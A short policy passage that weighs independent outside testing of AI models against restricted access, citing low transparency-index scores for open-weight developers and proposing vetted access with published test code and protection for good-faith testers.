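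The opposing argument is that independent research is one of the best grounds for trust. If a developer or government chooses every tester, buyers have to trust that choice as well as the results. A researcher with a downloaded copy of the model can investigate questions the developer overlooked and publish unwelcome findings without losing access. Others can repeat the test. However, open weights do not give buyers all the information they need. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged only 30 on the Index although they publish their weights, and Stanford HAI warns against assuming that a company with open models is open about its practices.

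There is a convincing case for restricting access to a small number of models with dangerous cyber or biological abilities, especially while defenders are still preparing. The case is much weaker for keeping researchers waiting indefinitely or withholding test methods that are not themselves dangerous. A developer could limit such a model to vetted users and still publish most of its test code, promise not to sue good-faith testers, and set a deadline for answering academic applications.
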